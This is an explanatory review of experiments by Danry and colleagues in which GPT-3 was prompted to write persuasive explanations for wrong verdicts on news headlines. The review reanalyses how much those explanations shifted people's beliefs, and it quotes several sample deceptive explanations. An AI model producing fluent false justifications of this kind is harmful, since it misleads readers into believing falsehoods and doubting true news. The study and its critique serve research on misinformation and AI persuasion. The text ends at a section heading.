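# Danry and colleagues' study of deceptive AI explanations and belief in news headlines

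## The question and the design of the experiment

Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, reported that people revised their ratings of news headlines more after reading an AI-written argument for the wrong verdict than after one for the right verdict. They also reported that a wrong verdict misled people more when it came with a reason.

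The paper appeared at CHI, a leading academic conference on how people use computers. Its authors worked at the MIT Media Lab, Northwestern University and Stanford University. In their online experiment, 589 people rated true and false headlines, saw an AI verdict on each one, and could then change their rating. Half of the verdicts were wrong. About half of the participants saw only the verdicts, and the rest also saw a sentence or two of reasons. The AI was GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, which is a program that continues a given piece of text.

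### Why a reason might mislead

Many AI researchers expected explanations to help. Someone who sees only a verdict can only accept or reject it, while someone who also sees a reason can, in principle, check the reason and reject bad verdicts. Some evidence supported this. Epstein, Foppiani and colleagues (2021), in *Do explanations increase the effectiveness of AI-crowd generated fake news warnings?*, compared plain warnings on false news with warnings that also explained how the warning system worked. (Ziv Epstein also co-wrote the deceptive-explanations study.) Both kinds helped people choose better between true and false news when deciding what to share. The explained warnings did somewhat better, though the evidence for that difference was only "directional". *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) reports an experiment in which people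 who saw explanations of an AI's recommendations answered 74% of questions correctly, compared with 68% for people who saw none. But the effect of a given style of explanation depended on whether the AI's recommendation was right.

Earlier psychology research was less encouraging. In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) had an experimenter approach people at a library photocopier and ask to go first. The experimenter gave some people no reason, told some "because I'm in a rush", and told others "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a photocopier and so explains nothing. The researchers called this empty kind of reason "placebic" information. When the experimenter had fewer pages to copy than the person at the machine, 60% agreed without a reason, 93% with the empty reason and 94% with the real one. When the experimenter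 had more pages, the figures were 24%, 24% and 42%.

Danry and colleagues cite the 1978 study by Langer and colleagues as evidence that a reason raises compliance even when it is trivial or nonsensical. The data are weak support for that claim. The study had 120 participants, with only 15 or 16 in each of the small-favor groups. Andrew Gelman reanalyzed the results in *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024). With small and large favors pooled, the empty reason raised agreement from 37.5% to 50%, a gain of 12.5 points with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of 11. For small favors alone, the gain was 33 points with a standard error of 14. That is statistically significant by the usual standard, but it is one of many comparisons the researchers could have picked out. The empty reason had no effect for large favors. Langer and colleagues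 had predicted this because they expected people to start listening to the content once the request took some effort. *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025), which also uses placebic information to test AI explanations, includes this condition in its account of the 1978 result, though popular retellings tend to omit it.

In *Mindlessness or mindfulness*, Folkes (1985) reported four studies modeled on the photocopier experiment that failed to replicate its finding. She concluded that people do process the reasons they hear. For example, they were less willing to give way to someone who didn't want to wait than to someone who felt sick. Gelman notes that Folkes changed the conditions and wording, so this was not an exact replication, and Langer's team replied that "people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not". The CHI paper cites Folkes as extending Langer's finding, which is close to the reverse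 of what she concluded.

Eiband, Buschek and colleagues had already tested the idea in software in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019). They gave 30 people a prototype nutrition recommender with real explanations, empty ones or none. They found that empty explanations may draw about as much trust as real ones, but the result is tentative because each group had only about ten people.

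The suspicion was therefore reasonable, but the evidence for it was thin. Letting a stranger use the photocopier is also different from believing a headline. The new experiment measured belief directly, and most of its reasons asserted facts, many of them invented. It therefore tests whether a wrong verdict is more persuasive when it comes with a reason that appears to have some content, rather than whether any reason, even an empty one, would work.

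### What "deceptive" means here

A *label* is the AI's verdict on a headline, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE" (the paper calls this a "classification"). An *explanation* is a label followed by a short AI-written reason. Either is *honest* if the verdict is correct and *deceptive* if it is wrong.

The researchers gave GPT-3 a headline and an opening, either "This is TRUE because..." or "This is FALSE because...", and the model completed the explanation. They counted the explanation as deceptive if the opening contradicted the facts. The term is loaded, but here it doesn't imply that the AI intended to deceive. A summary page, MIT Media Lab's *Deceptive Reasoning by AI Can Amplify Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025), connects the work to AI systems that persuade people with "hidden motives", but the experiment included no such system. The setup more closely resembles a chatbot that gets a fact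 wrong and justifies the error fluently, or a propagandist who requests a justification for a claim already chosen.

In "explainable AI" research, an "explanation" usually reveals how the AI reached its verdict. These explanations don't, because the researchers supplied the verdict themselves.

The label "honest" is just as narrow, since it describes only an explanation's verdict and not the quality of its reason. For example, the honest explanation for the true headline "Accused hate groups receive pandemic aid" was that the claim refers to a study of state and city pandemic plans, which has no bearing on whether hate groups got money.

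Finally, the researchers distinguished *logically valid* explanations from invalid ones. An explanation is valid if its truth would guarantee that the AI's verdict is true, and invalid if it would not. A valid explanation can still be false. For the true headline "Biden Visits U.S. Troops in Poland", the deceptive explanation said that Biden had never visited troops in Poland. The researchers coded this false explanation as valid because, if it were true, the headline would have to be false.

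### From pilot to published paper

The project began with a pilot, reported in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing*. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022) collected 1,792 judgments from 128 people on 14 headlines, and found that deceptive AI systems that gave explanations were as convincing as honest ones. They also varied whether participants believed the explanations came from a human or an AI fact-checker.

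The larger experiment came next. The team's code repository, *deceptive-ai*, has a release date of July 21, 2023, and the abstract in the archived copy, *mitmedialab/deceptive-AI*, already gives the full count of 1,192 participants. *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024), a preprint from August 2024, describes an experiment in which some participants rated news headlines and others rated trivia, such as whether the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators.

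The 2025 CHI paper reports the headline half of the same experiment as the preprint, with 589 participants who each gave 20 ratings, for a total of 11,780. Every coefficient in its main regression table for headlines matches the preprint's, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence. The trivia results are in the CHI paper's appendix, and adding reasons to wrong labels made no detectable difference there.

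The change of sample left some inconsistencies in the reported figures. The CHI paper's methods section reports 23,840 observations from 589 people, but that count is for the full 1,192. Both versions also report a mean age of 39, with half the sample female, 72% white, and 142 people fluent in a second language. These figures are unlikely to fit both samples exactly, and they probably describe the larger one. The two halves in the preprint, 589 and 610, add up to 1,199, seven more than its reported total of 1,192. None of these discrepancies is large enough to affect the results.

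The printed author list of the CHI paper also leaves out Pattie Maes, an equal contributor, because of a technical error when the team entered the names. In a note on the first page, the team asks readers to include her when they cite the work.

### Making the explanations

The researchers started with 40 true and false headlines. To set the style of the explanations, they showed GPT-3 twelve samples drawn at random from LIAR-PLUS, a public dataset of 12,836 short statements paired with reasoning from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. The model then generated five honest and five deceptive explanations for each headline by completing the openings "TRUE because" and "FALSE because".

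The researchers ranked explanations higher if they were close in meaning to the headline and repeated few words, then checked the top-ranked ones by hand. Each author independently judged whether the content was true and whether the explanation was logically valid. A professional fact-checker had instructed them on judging truth, and they assessed validity by breaking each explanation into premises, inferences and a conclusion. They settled disagreements by discussion. They then dropped explanations whose truth or falsity did not match the headline's, though they do not explain how they applied this rule to explanations that argue against the headline. Finally, they removed items at random until valid and invalid explanations were roughly balanced.

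That left 28 headlines, each with one honest and one deceptive explanation. By a count of the stimulus list in the preprint, 11 are false and 17 are true. Fourteen of the 28 deceptive explanations are logically valid, of which ten are arguments against true headlines and only four are arguments for false ones. The honest and deceptive sets did not differ detectably in word count, sentiment, reading level or subjectivity, so length or tone is unlikely to explain a difference in their effects.

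One of the false headlines was "Planned Parenthood announced 'Abort-a-Palooza' on April 2". Depending on the group and the luck of the draw, a participant saw one of four responses to it, paraphrased here in the lower row:

| | Honest | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | "This is FALSE" | "This is TRUE" |
| Explanation | FALSE: according to the organization, it has said nothing about any such event. | TRUE: the organization announced a national bus tour for its "Abortion Without Apology" campaign, with Raleigh among the stops. |

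The researchers coded the honest explanation as valid and the deceptive one as invalid. A bus tour could be real under another name even if nobody had announced an Abort-a-Palooza. The deceptive explanation might still persuade readers because it names a campaign and a city, which makes it sound like something a reporter looked up.

Other items were much weaker. For a false headline about Michelle Obama filing for divorce, the deceptive explanation was a quotation about Hillary Clinton amounting to a third Obama term. Danry and colleagues say GPT-3 was the most advanced language model available when they ran the experiment, but newer models have long since superseded it. Their description of the selection as showing deceptive explanations "at their best" also needs qualifying, because although the ranking favored polished text, the later balancing step deliberately kept half of the deceptive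 explanations logically invalid. A current model without that constraint would write better ones.

### What the participants did

The researchers used Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay, to recruit US citizens who reported being fluent in English. They randomly assigned each person to headlines or trivia, and to labels or explanations. Of the 589 people who rated headlines, 289 saw labels only and 300 saw explanations.

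Each participant saw 20 headlines in random order. They first gave each headline a *belief rating* on a slider from 1 ("Definitely False") to 5 ("Definitely True"), with one decimal place. They then saw the AI's feedback and were invited to revise their rating. The slider started at their first answer, so leaving it alone recorded no change. Participants also rated how much they knew about the topic. After the last headline, they answered three puzzles from the cognitive reflection test, which measures whether people question an intuitive but wrong answer, and six questions about their trust in the AI.

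Suppose someone rates the Planned Parenthood headline at 2, reads the deceptive explanation and changes the rating to 3, a move of one point in the wrong direction. This person had three points of *room to move* toward "true", the direction the AI argued for. With the honest explanation, they would have had only one point of room, from 2 down to 1. A person's *discernment* is the gap between their average rating of true headlines and their average rating of false ones, and it shrinks when deceptive feedback works.

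Every participant saw a mix of honest and deceptive feedback. The study therefore compares honest and deceptive explanations within the same 300 people, but it compares labels and explanations between two separate groups. No group went without AI feedback, and the first ratings serve as the baseline.

Half of the AI's verdicts were wrong, so a participant who always followed it would have been right about half the time. The researchers told participants only at the end that some of the feedback had been deceptive.

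## What an explanation adds to a wrong label

In the abstract they archived with their data, Danry and colleagues already compare wrong labels given alone with wrong labels given with explanations. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the two groups too large to be chance must come from the explanations.

Adding an explanation to a wrong label made it modestly more misleading, by about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale. Most of the misleading effect came from the label alone.

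### The average ratings

Danry and colleagues report the result as a regression, a formula that starts from one reference case and lists what to add for every departure from it. Here the reference case is a false headline with an honest label, which people rated 1.68 on average after seeing the AI's verdict. The formula then has seven adjustments:

- +1.94 if the headline is true
- −0.07 if the label comes with a reason
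- +0.71 if the verdict is wrong
- +0.22 if the headline is true and there is a reason
- −1.72 if the headline is true and the verdict is wrong
- +0.32 if the verdict is wrong and there is a reason
- −0.72 if all three hold

Adding up the adjustments that apply gives the average rating in each of the eight situations. The paper doesn't print these averages, so the sums below are not the researchers' own:

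| Feedback | False headlines | True headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest label | 1.68 | 1.68 + 1.94 = 3.62 | 1.94 |
| Honest explanation | 1.68 − 0.07 = 1.61 | 1.68 + 1.94 − 0.07 + 0.22 = 3.77 | 2.16 |
| Deceptive label | 1.68 + 0.71 = 2.39 | 1.68 + 1.94 + 0.71 − 1.72 = 2.61 | 0.22 |
| Deceptive explanation | 1.68 − 0.07 + 0.71 + 0.32 = 2.64 | 1.68 + 1.94 − 0.07 + 0.71 + 0.22 − 1.72 + 0.32 − 0.72 = 2.36 | −0.28 |

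A separate regression in the paper's appendix, which covers only the people who saw explanations, leads to the same four averages for them.

For false headlines, switching from an honest label to a deceptive one raised the average rating from 1.68 to 2.39, and adding an explanation raised it to 2.64. The label therefore accounts for 0.71 of the 0.96 rise, or about three quarters. For true headlines, the deceptive label lowered the average by 1.01 and the explanation lowered it by another 0.25, so the label accounts for about four fifths of the drop.

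A wrong label without an explanation reduced people's discernment from 1.94 to 0.22. With deceptive explanations, discernment was −0.28, meaning that people on average rated true headlines slightly lower than false ones. The regression table gives no margin of error for −0.28, so the safer reading is that discernment vanished rather than reversed.

The average rating of 2.64 for false headlines is still on the doubting side of the midpoint, on a slider with "Probably False" at 2 and "Probably True" at 4, so the increase doesn't mean that the typical participant came to believe them. Individual ratings typically varied by more than a point around these averages, so a quarter of a point is a small shift for any one person.

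Reasons raised discernment by a statistically significant 0.22 when the verdict was right, but cut it by 0.50 when the verdict was wrong. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern among 308 people answering factual questions with an AI's help. Explanations increased their reliance on both right and wrong answers.

Whether reasons do more harm than good therefore depends on how often the AI is wrong. In this experiment it was wrong half the time, and the losses outweighed the gains. If both effects stayed the same size, reasons would improve discernment overall once the AI was right about 70% of the time (0.50 divided by 0.72). This estimate is rough at best, because people would probably trust a more accurate AI more, and its remaining errors might then mislead them more.

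The table compares kinds of feedback with each other, and doesn't show where people started. For that, the appendix compares first ratings with the ratings after a deceptive explanation, and reports that accuracy fell by 14 percentage points. (The test statistic printed next to this figure is a negative F value, which is impossible, so there is a typo somewhere.)

### Why the paper's own numbers look larger

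The paper's text makes the effects seem larger than these averages do. Danry and colleagues write that deceptive labels decreased belief in true headlines with a coefficient of −1.72, and that deceptive explanations decreased it "further" with a coefficient of −0.72. A reader who took these as points on the scale would conclude that a deceptive explanation lowers the average rating of a true headline by 2.44 points, from 3.62 to 1.18 (close to "Definitely False"), but the actual average was 2.36.

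Both coefficients are *interaction terms*, so each gives the difference between two effects, not the size of either one. A wrong verdict changed the rating of false headlines by +0.71 and that of true headlines by −1.01, a difference of −1.72. The effect on true headlines is the sum of the effect on false headlines and this difference: 0.71 − 1.72 = −1.01.

The −0.72 is the difference between two changes in discernment. Adding reasons changed discernment by +0.22 under honest feedback and by −0.50 under deceptive feedback. For a true headline with a wrong label, the effect of adding a reason is the sum of all four terms that involve a reason: −0.07 + 0.22 + 0.32 − 0.72 = −0.25. The +0.32 quoted in the paper for false headlines is also a difference between changes, so it is slightly larger than the actual rise of 0.25 from a bare wrong label to a deceptive explanation.

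The interaction terms are still good evidence that reasons worked differently on wrong verdicts than on right ones. Their p-values, which measure how often chance alone would produce a result at least this extreme, are 0.009 for the 0.32 and 0.0001 for the −0.72. But those p-values apply to the differences between effects, and the regression table gives no standard error for the quarter-point effects themselves.

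### Trivia

For the half of the original sample that rated trivia, the coefficients were 0.01 (p = 0.94) and −0.28 (p = 0.19), compared with 0.32 and −0.72 for headlines. Neither trivia coefficient was significant. Ratings of false trivia with a wrong label averaged 3.48 without a reason and 3.47 with one. For true trivia, the averages were 2.43 without a reason and 2.25 with one.

The labels, however, had a stronger effect than they had on headlines. A wrong label with no explanation raised the rating of false trivia by 1.19 points and lowered that of true trivia by 1.38. As a result, people rated false statements a full point higher than true ones.

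Danry and colleagues conjecture that people care less about trivia, so they accept a verdict on it without needing a reason, whereas news is more personal and it takes more to change their minds about it. Participants felt less knowledgeable about the false trivia than about the false headlines (2.25 against 2.71 on a five-point scale), though there was no such difference for true items. The conjecture fits the larger effect of the labels, but the experiment didn't test it. Alternatively, the explanations for trivia may have added little. For example, the deceptive explanation for the claim that the Empire State Building has more than 70 elevators was that it has only 44, which adds little more than a number to the label "false".

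The trivia data don't confirm the result for news headlines, but they also don't show that explanations work for news and not for trivia. The trivia estimates are imprecise, and the −0.28 has a standard error of 0.22. The gap between −0.72 and −0.28 is 0.44, with a standard error of about 0.29 if you combine the errors of the two separate samples, so it could easily be chance.

### Who was easier to mislead

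The researchers also explored whether some people resisted deceptive explanations better than others. They put each trait on a common scale, measured in standard deviations. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between an average participant and one who scores higher than five in six of the others.

*Trust in the AI* had the clearest association. For each additional unit of trust, people rated false headlines 0.32 points higher when a bare label wrongly called them true, and true headlines 0.13 points lower when a label wrongly called them false. More trusting people also did slightly better when the labels were right, as you'd expect if they follow the AI more. (These figures are again sums of the coefficients in the paper's table. The paper's text gives somewhat different coefficients, −0.64 and 0.38 instead of −0.58 and 0.35.) Adding a reason to the label didn't detectably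 change the role of trust. However, participants answered the trust questions at the end, so the causation could run the other way: agreeing with the AI for 20 headlines could have led someone to rate it as trustworthy.

Cognitive reflection made no significant difference to the effect of wrong verdicts, with or without reasons. Danry and colleagues suggest that people who would normally stop and think might defer to an AI fact-checker instead. That could be true, but a non-significant result is weak evidence for it, particularly when reflection was measured with three puzzles. The data don't rule out a moderate protective effect.

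The result for self-rated knowledge is the most surprising and the easiest to misread. Danry and colleagues report that people who considered themselves knowledgeable about a headline "might even be more susceptible" to deceptive explanations of false news, based on a coefficient of 0.18 (p = 0.02). The MIT Media Lab repeats the point in its summary and calls it a paradox.

But 0.18 is another interaction term. With a bare wrong label, people who rated their knowledge one unit higher rated false headlines 0.16 lower, so their knowledge seemed to protect them a little. With a deceptive explanation, their ratings were still lower, but only by 0.05. The explanation changed the ratings of self-described experts more than those of others, but only because the experts had been more skeptical of the bare label, and their final ratings were about the same as everyone else's. They were also better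 at telling true headlines from false ones under every kind of feedback, including deceptive explanations.

Even this weaker claim is shaky. The researchers tested whether any of three traits changed the effect of adding a reason to a wrong label, for two kinds of headline. Of the six tests, only this one was significant. If none of the traits changed the effect, six independent tests would still produce at least one p-value of 0.02 or lower about one time in nine. For trivia, the corresponding coefficient was −0.16, in the opposite direction. According to the methods section, participants also answered the knowledge question after revising their ratings, so a plausible explanation may have made some of them feel better informed than they were.

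### Logical validity

Invalid logic seemed to weaken deceptive explanations. For false headlines, logically invalid explanations persuaded people less than valid ones (coefficient −0.35, p = 0.02). For true headlines, there was no significant difference. Danry and colleagues take this as a reason to teach people to spot invalid arguments.

The size of the effect needs the same correction as before. Adding up the terms in the table gives an average of 2.58 for false headlines with valid deceptive explanations and 2.35 for those with invalid ones, a gap of 0.23. For true headlines, the averages are 2.48 and 2.46. The paper's text prints the true-headline term as −0.31, but the table has +0.31. The claim in the paper's discussion that invalid explanations of false headlines had no effect on people is also too strong. In the table, false headlines scored 0.57 higher with an invalid explanation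 for the wrong verdict than with an invalid explanation for the right one.

A more basic problem is that the regression behind these numbers seems to include the 289 people who saw only labels, whose ratings could not have depended on an explanation's validity. According to the text, the analysis covers only ratings where people saw an explanation, which would be about 6,000, but the table lists 11,780, the total for everyone. The averages suggest that the table is right. People who saw deceptive explanations gave false headlines an average of 2.64, and no mixture of 2.58 and 2.35 can produce that. The other three combinations of headline and verdict have the same mismatch. Including the label-only group might have diluted a real effect or created an apparent one out of differences between headlines.

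Such differences are a serious worry because the result for false headlines rests on only four valid deceptive explanations and seven invalid ones, and nobody saw a valid and an invalid argument for the same false claim. The headlines with invalid explanations include "Dick Cheney Hanged at GITMO" and "Biden Admin Begs Trump for Nuclear Command Codes". Those with valid explanations include one about Elon Musk offering to buy and then delete Facebook, which is strange but much more plausible than a secret execution. People may simply have found some of the headlines harder to believe.

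It's also doubtful that the coding captured logical validity. At least three of the four "valid" explanations would not guarantee the verdict even if they were true:

- For the Facebook headline, the explanation was that Musk had offered to buy the company. It doesn't mention deleting it.
- For "Putin Bombs Biden-Owned Villa in Ukraine", the explanation was that bombs had hit a highway near a village where Biden has a villa.
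- For a headline about Putin being accused of beheading bioweapon engineers, the explanation was that Kyiv had accused pro-Russian forces of beheading some engineers, with no mention of Putin's involvement or of bioweapons.

These arguments are close to the point but invalid. They may differ from the seven others in sounding more like support for the headline. MIT Media Lab comes close to this reading in its summary, where it defines "logically invalid" as "unrelated to the news title". That definition isn't right either, because the invalid explanation about Planned Parenthood's bus tour is clearly related to its headline.

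An additional analysis in the 2024 preprint fits the idea that an explanation's effect depends on how well it appears to support the AI's verdict. Danry and colleagues had GPT-4, a later OpenAI model, estimate from 0 to 1 how likely the public would be to think that each claim in an explanation supported the verdict. The analysis seems to use only people who saw deceptive explanations, with 3,023 ratings. For false headlines, full apparent support was associated with a rating 1.26 points higher than no apparent support (p < 0.001). For true headlines, the total difference was only about 0.10 after adding the interaction term. The support scores are a model's guesses about what people would think, and they cover the same 11 false headlines, so the analysis is not conclusive. Kim and colleagues offer some independent support. Their participants relied less on wrong answers when the explanations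 contradicted themselves, although only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. A conflict between two sentences is also easier to notice than a conclusion that doesn't follow.

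## Whether deceptive explanations persuade more than honest ones

The full title of the 2025 paper ends with the claim that deceptive explanations change beliefs "More Often than Honest Explanations". Ratings did move further after deceptive explanations, but most people start out leaning toward the truth, so their ratings have more room to move toward a wrong answer than toward a right one. Measured as a share of that room, honest explanations shifted ratings more on false headlines, and deceptive ones shifted them more on true headlines. The team's earlier pilot had the opposite pattern.

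### The reported difference

For the 300 people who saw explanations, Danry and colleagues measured how far each rating moved after the AI's feedback, ignoring the direction. The average movements were:

| | Honest explanation | Deceptive explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 0.39 | 0.68 | 0.29 (p = 0.003) |
| True headlines | 0.54 | 0.94 | 0.40 (p < 0.0001) |

In the paper's appendix, the columns with these numbers are headed "News Headlines" and "Trivia Items", which must be a mistake. The paper's text says the two differences are for false and true headlines, and the number of ratings in each column fits this. The columns cover 2,336 and 3,664 ratings, which add up to the 6,000 expected from 300 people rating 20 headlines each. The ratio between them is also nearly the same as that of the 11 false to 17 true headlines.

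Both differences are statistically significant, but how far people moved their ratings varied a lot. The kind of explanation accounts for only 2% of that variation on false headlines and 4% on true ones, so it barely helps predict how far a person moved any one rating.

The paper also doesn't report how many ratings changed. An average movement of 0.68 could mean that everyone moved by about two thirds of a point, or that one person in three moved by two points.

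Danry and colleagues state in the abstract that they preregistered the experiment, meaning that they filed an analysis plan in advance, but they mark the comparison of honest and deceptive explanations as "not preregistered". In the preprint, they attach the same note to the trivia results and call the analysis of the explanations' wording and apparent support post hoc. The comparison of wrong labels with and without reasons has no such note. The claim about honest explanations is also missing from the abstract they archived with their data in 2023, but it appears in the preprint a year later.

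The researchers could have compared the explanations in several reasonable ways, and the answer depends on which one they chose. Their analysis was unplanned, though it could still be right.

### Room to move

Someone who rates a false headline at 2 can move one point toward "false" and three toward "true". If each explanation moved the person half of the available distance, the honest one would shift the rating by 0.5 points and the deceptive one by 1.5, even though they were equally persuasive in that sense.

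The paper doesn't report the average first ratings, but you can work them out if nearly all movement followed the AI's advice. False headlines averaged 1.61 after honest explanations, so a fall of 0.39 implies a starting average of 2.00. They averaged 2.64 after deceptive explanations, so a rise of 0.68 implies a starting average of 1.96. For true headlines, the same method gives starting averages of 3.23 with honest explanations and 3.30 with deceptive ones.

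| | Estimated first rating | Room to move | Movement | Share of room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False headline, honest explanation | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.39 | 39% |
| False headline, deceptive explanation | 1.96 | 3.04 | 0.68 | 22% |
| True headline, honest explanation | 3.23 | 1.77 | 0.54 | 31% |
| True headline, deceptive explanation | 3.30 | 2.30 | 0.94 | 41% |

These shares are estimates from the published averages, not results that the researchers calculated, and they have no margin of error.

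The assumption behind these estimates can be checked because participants were randomly given either the honest or the deceptive explanation for a headline. Their first ratings should therefore be about the same in both cases, and the two estimates agree to within 0.04 points for false headlines and 0.07 for true ones. If many people had moved against the advice, the estimates would have differed more.

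Research on advice-taking uses a similar measure, the "weight of advice": how far people move toward an adviser's estimate, as a fraction of the distance to it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* pools 129 datasets with 17,296 people. On average, people moved 32% of the way toward advisers whose descriptions suggested low quality, 37% toward those with neutral descriptions and 48% toward those whose descriptions suggested high quality. If you treat "TRUE" as advice to answer 5 and "FALSE" as advice to answer 1, the 22% to 41% that people moved toward the AI's answer looks fairly ordinary.

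Another sensible correction, besides share of room, is to read the slider as a probability, with 1 as 0% and 5 as 100%, and work out how much the odds changed. A crude calculation from the averages gives a factor of about 1.9 for honest explanations of false headlines and 2.2 for deceptive ones. For true headlines, the factors are 1.8 and 2.6. So which kind of explanation persuades more on false headlines depends on the measure, but deceptive explanations persuade more on true headlines under both.

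Even that lead is uncertain, because the estimates don't fit the 14-point fall in accuracy that the appendix reports for deceptive explanations. If 100 accuracy points cover the whole slider, a 14-point fall is a movement of 0.56 on the slider, but the movements in the table average 0.84. Danry and colleagues don't explain the conversion. If 0.56 is correct, deceptive explanations would have almost no lead on true headlines when movement is measured as a share of the room available. The estimated first ratings agree with each other, which supports 0.84, and the raw ratings that Danry and colleagues published in their code repository could show which figure is correct.

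### The same asymmetry without reasons

Deceptive labels also moved people's ratings further than honest ones when they came without explanations. The 289 people who saw only labels were assigned at random, so their first ratings should have averaged about the same as everyone else's, roughly 1.98 for false headlines and 3.27 for true ones. From those starting points, honest labels moved the average by about 0.30 for false headlines and 0.35 for true ones, while deceptive labels moved it by about 0.41 and 0.66.

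That accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between honest and deceptive explanations on true headlines, and over a third of the gap on false ones. These fractions are rough, since a small difference between the two groups' first ratings would change them. But at least part of the gap seems unrelated to the content of the explanations.

Adding an explanation strengthened a correct label almost as much as a wrong one, relative to how far belief could still move on the scale. With a correct label, the explanation shifted belief by 0.07 points for false headlines and 0.15 for true ones, or about 7% and 9% of the remaining distance. With a wrong label, it shifted belief by 0.25 points for both, or about 8% and 11% of the remaining distance.

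### What a wrong explanation costs

The raw changes still help estimate how much damage an AI's errors do. Honest explanations increased discernment by 0.93 points (0.39 + 0.54), and deceptive ones reduced it by 1.62 (0.68 + 0.94), so it would take about 1.7 honest explanations to offset one deceptive one.

If those effects stayed constant, an AI that explains its verdicts would need to be right about 64% of the time for people to judge headlines better with it than without it. The earlier figure of 70% is the accuracy at which adding reasons to labels starts to help. The two estimates are equally rough.

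How far an explanation shifts people's beliefs depends on where they start. *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, a systematic review and meta-analysis, reports that people rate true news as more accurate than false news. Since they already lean toward the right verdict, a wrong one usually has more room to move them. For a popular misconception, which most people start out believing, honest explanations would probably produce the larger raw shift.

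A cleaner test would use only ratings that began at the midpoint of 3, which could move two points in either direction. Danry and colleagues recommend that future studies examine how the strength of people's prior beliefs affects their response to explanations. In their own experiment, they already recorded how strongly each participant believed each headline before seeing the AI's feedback.

### The pilot's opposite pattern

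For the pilot, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2022), in *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are Just as Convincing as Honest*, used the same model and a similar procedure to produce explanations for 14 headlines. They asked 128 people to judge each headline before and after reading an explanation, and turned the answers into a weighted accuracy score:

| | Before | After honest explanation | After deceptive explanation |
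|---|---|---|---|
| False headlines | 62.7% | 79.3% | 25.8% |
| True headlines | 53.1% | 83.9% | 41.7% |

Deceptive explanations changed accuracy more than honest ones on false headlines (36.9 points against 16.6), but honest explanations had a much larger effect on true headlines (30.8 points against 11.4).

The pilot and main experiment results still differed after correcting for how far belief could move. In the pilot, honest explanations moved belief 45% of the available distance on false headlines, compared with 59% for deceptive ones. On true headlines, the figures were 66% for honest explanations and 21% for deceptive ones. The main experiment showed the opposite pattern, with honest explanations moving belief more on false headlines and deceptive ones moving it more on true headlines.

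The main experiment is much larger and deserves more weight. But the two studies used the same model and got opposite results, which suggests that the result depends heavily on the particular headlines and explanations. The main experiment had only 28 headlines, so a few unusually good or bad explanations could have affected its result too. More participants wouldn't fix this, because they would all read the same few explanations.

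The pilot's title is also stronger than its evidence. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations significantly reduced accuracy, and inferred that people were "just as likely" to believe them as honest ones. The finding shows that deceptive explanations worked, but not that they worked equally well.

The supposed source of the explanations made no detectable difference in the pilot. Participants were 56.1% accurate when they thought the explanations came from a human fact-checker and 57.6% accurate when they thought the explanations came from an AI, a difference well within chance. They also trusted the two sources almost equally. This gives some reason to doubt that people were deferring to the AI because it was an AI.

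### Novelty and the quality of the arguments

Danry and colleagues suggest that deceptive explanations may have been more persuasive because they were more novel or emotional. They cite earlier research that attributes the wider sharing of false news to novelty and to emotions such as fear, disgust and surprise. They didn't test this idea, and sharing a story is different from believing an argument about it.

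The study's data give little support to the idea that deceptive explanations persuade more because they are more emotional or novel. The honest and deceptive explanations had no detectable difference in sentiment, and a bare "This is FALSE" has no novel content. Deceptive explanations also changed belief most on true headlines, where many of them were flat denials. For a true headline about Florida creating an election police force, the deceptive explanation was only that the Florida House had neither passed nor considered such a bill. The explanation for the false headline about Dick Cheney's execution was far more lurid, describing a photograph of the body, but it belongs to the group that shifted belief least relative to how much belief could have changed.

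A simpler possibility is that it's easier to write a plausible denial than plausible evidence for something that never happened. In the preprint, Danry and colleagues report that GPT-4 generally rated deceptive explanations as more supportive of the AI's verdict when the headline was true than when it was false. That would help explain why deceptive explanations did relatively well on true headlines in the main experiment, but not why they did so badly on true headlines in the pilot.

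Many of the honest explanations were poor. The researchers coded about half of them as logically invalid, roughly the same share as for the deceptive ones. The only reason given for believing that Biden had visited US troops in Poland was "Biden was in Poland in March." The honest explanation for why Anthony Fauci had not won the Nobel Peace Prize was that Barack Obama won it in 2009, which doesn't rule out a prize for Fauci in another year. Some honest explanations also contained errors, such as calling Jens Stoltenberg NATO's deputy secretary-general when he was its secretary-general.

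The experiment compares mostly weak arguments for the truth with mostly weak arguments against it. That may be a fair comparison of two kinds of GPT-3 output, but it doesn't measure how persuasive deceptive explanations would be against a good fact-check that names a document or links to a reliable report.

Better logic alone might not have made the honest explanations much more persuasive. In the paper's regression on logical validity, belief in false headlines with a correct verdict averaged 1.66 when the honest explanation was valid and 1.78 when it was invalid. For true headlines, the averages were 3.70 and 3.72. But this regression appears to include people who never saw an explanation, so it could easily miss a real difference.

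### Limits of the experiment

Danry and colleagues acknowledge that they used only GPT-3 to generate the explanations and didn't compare it with other models or human writers. Later experiments cover newer models. The participants were US citizens fluent in English, and MIT Media Lab notes in its summary that the results may not carry over to other cultures and languages.

The experiment also measured only immediate effects, not whether a new belief lasted even a day. It didn't examine how people's trust would change if they used an unreliable AI for weeks and began to notice its mistakes. Participants saw one headline and one verdict, whereas people reading a news feed also see the publisher's name, other readers' comments and competing stories.

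Danry and colleagues also suggest interviewing people or asking them to think aloud, because the ratings alone don't show why anyone changed an answer. Some participants may have found an explanation convincing, while others may have moved the slider because they had just been asked whether they wanted to revise their estimate. A group that got the same question without AI feedback would have shown how much people revise on their own.

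## Later experiments and ways to reduce the harm

Later experiments with newer models confirm that an AI can argue people into false beliefs, but they don't show that it does this more easily than it argues people into true ones. The best-supported way to reduce the harm is to make the model refuse to argue for falsehoods. The evidence is weaker for remedies that depend on readers noticing a bad argument.

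### Conspiracy theories

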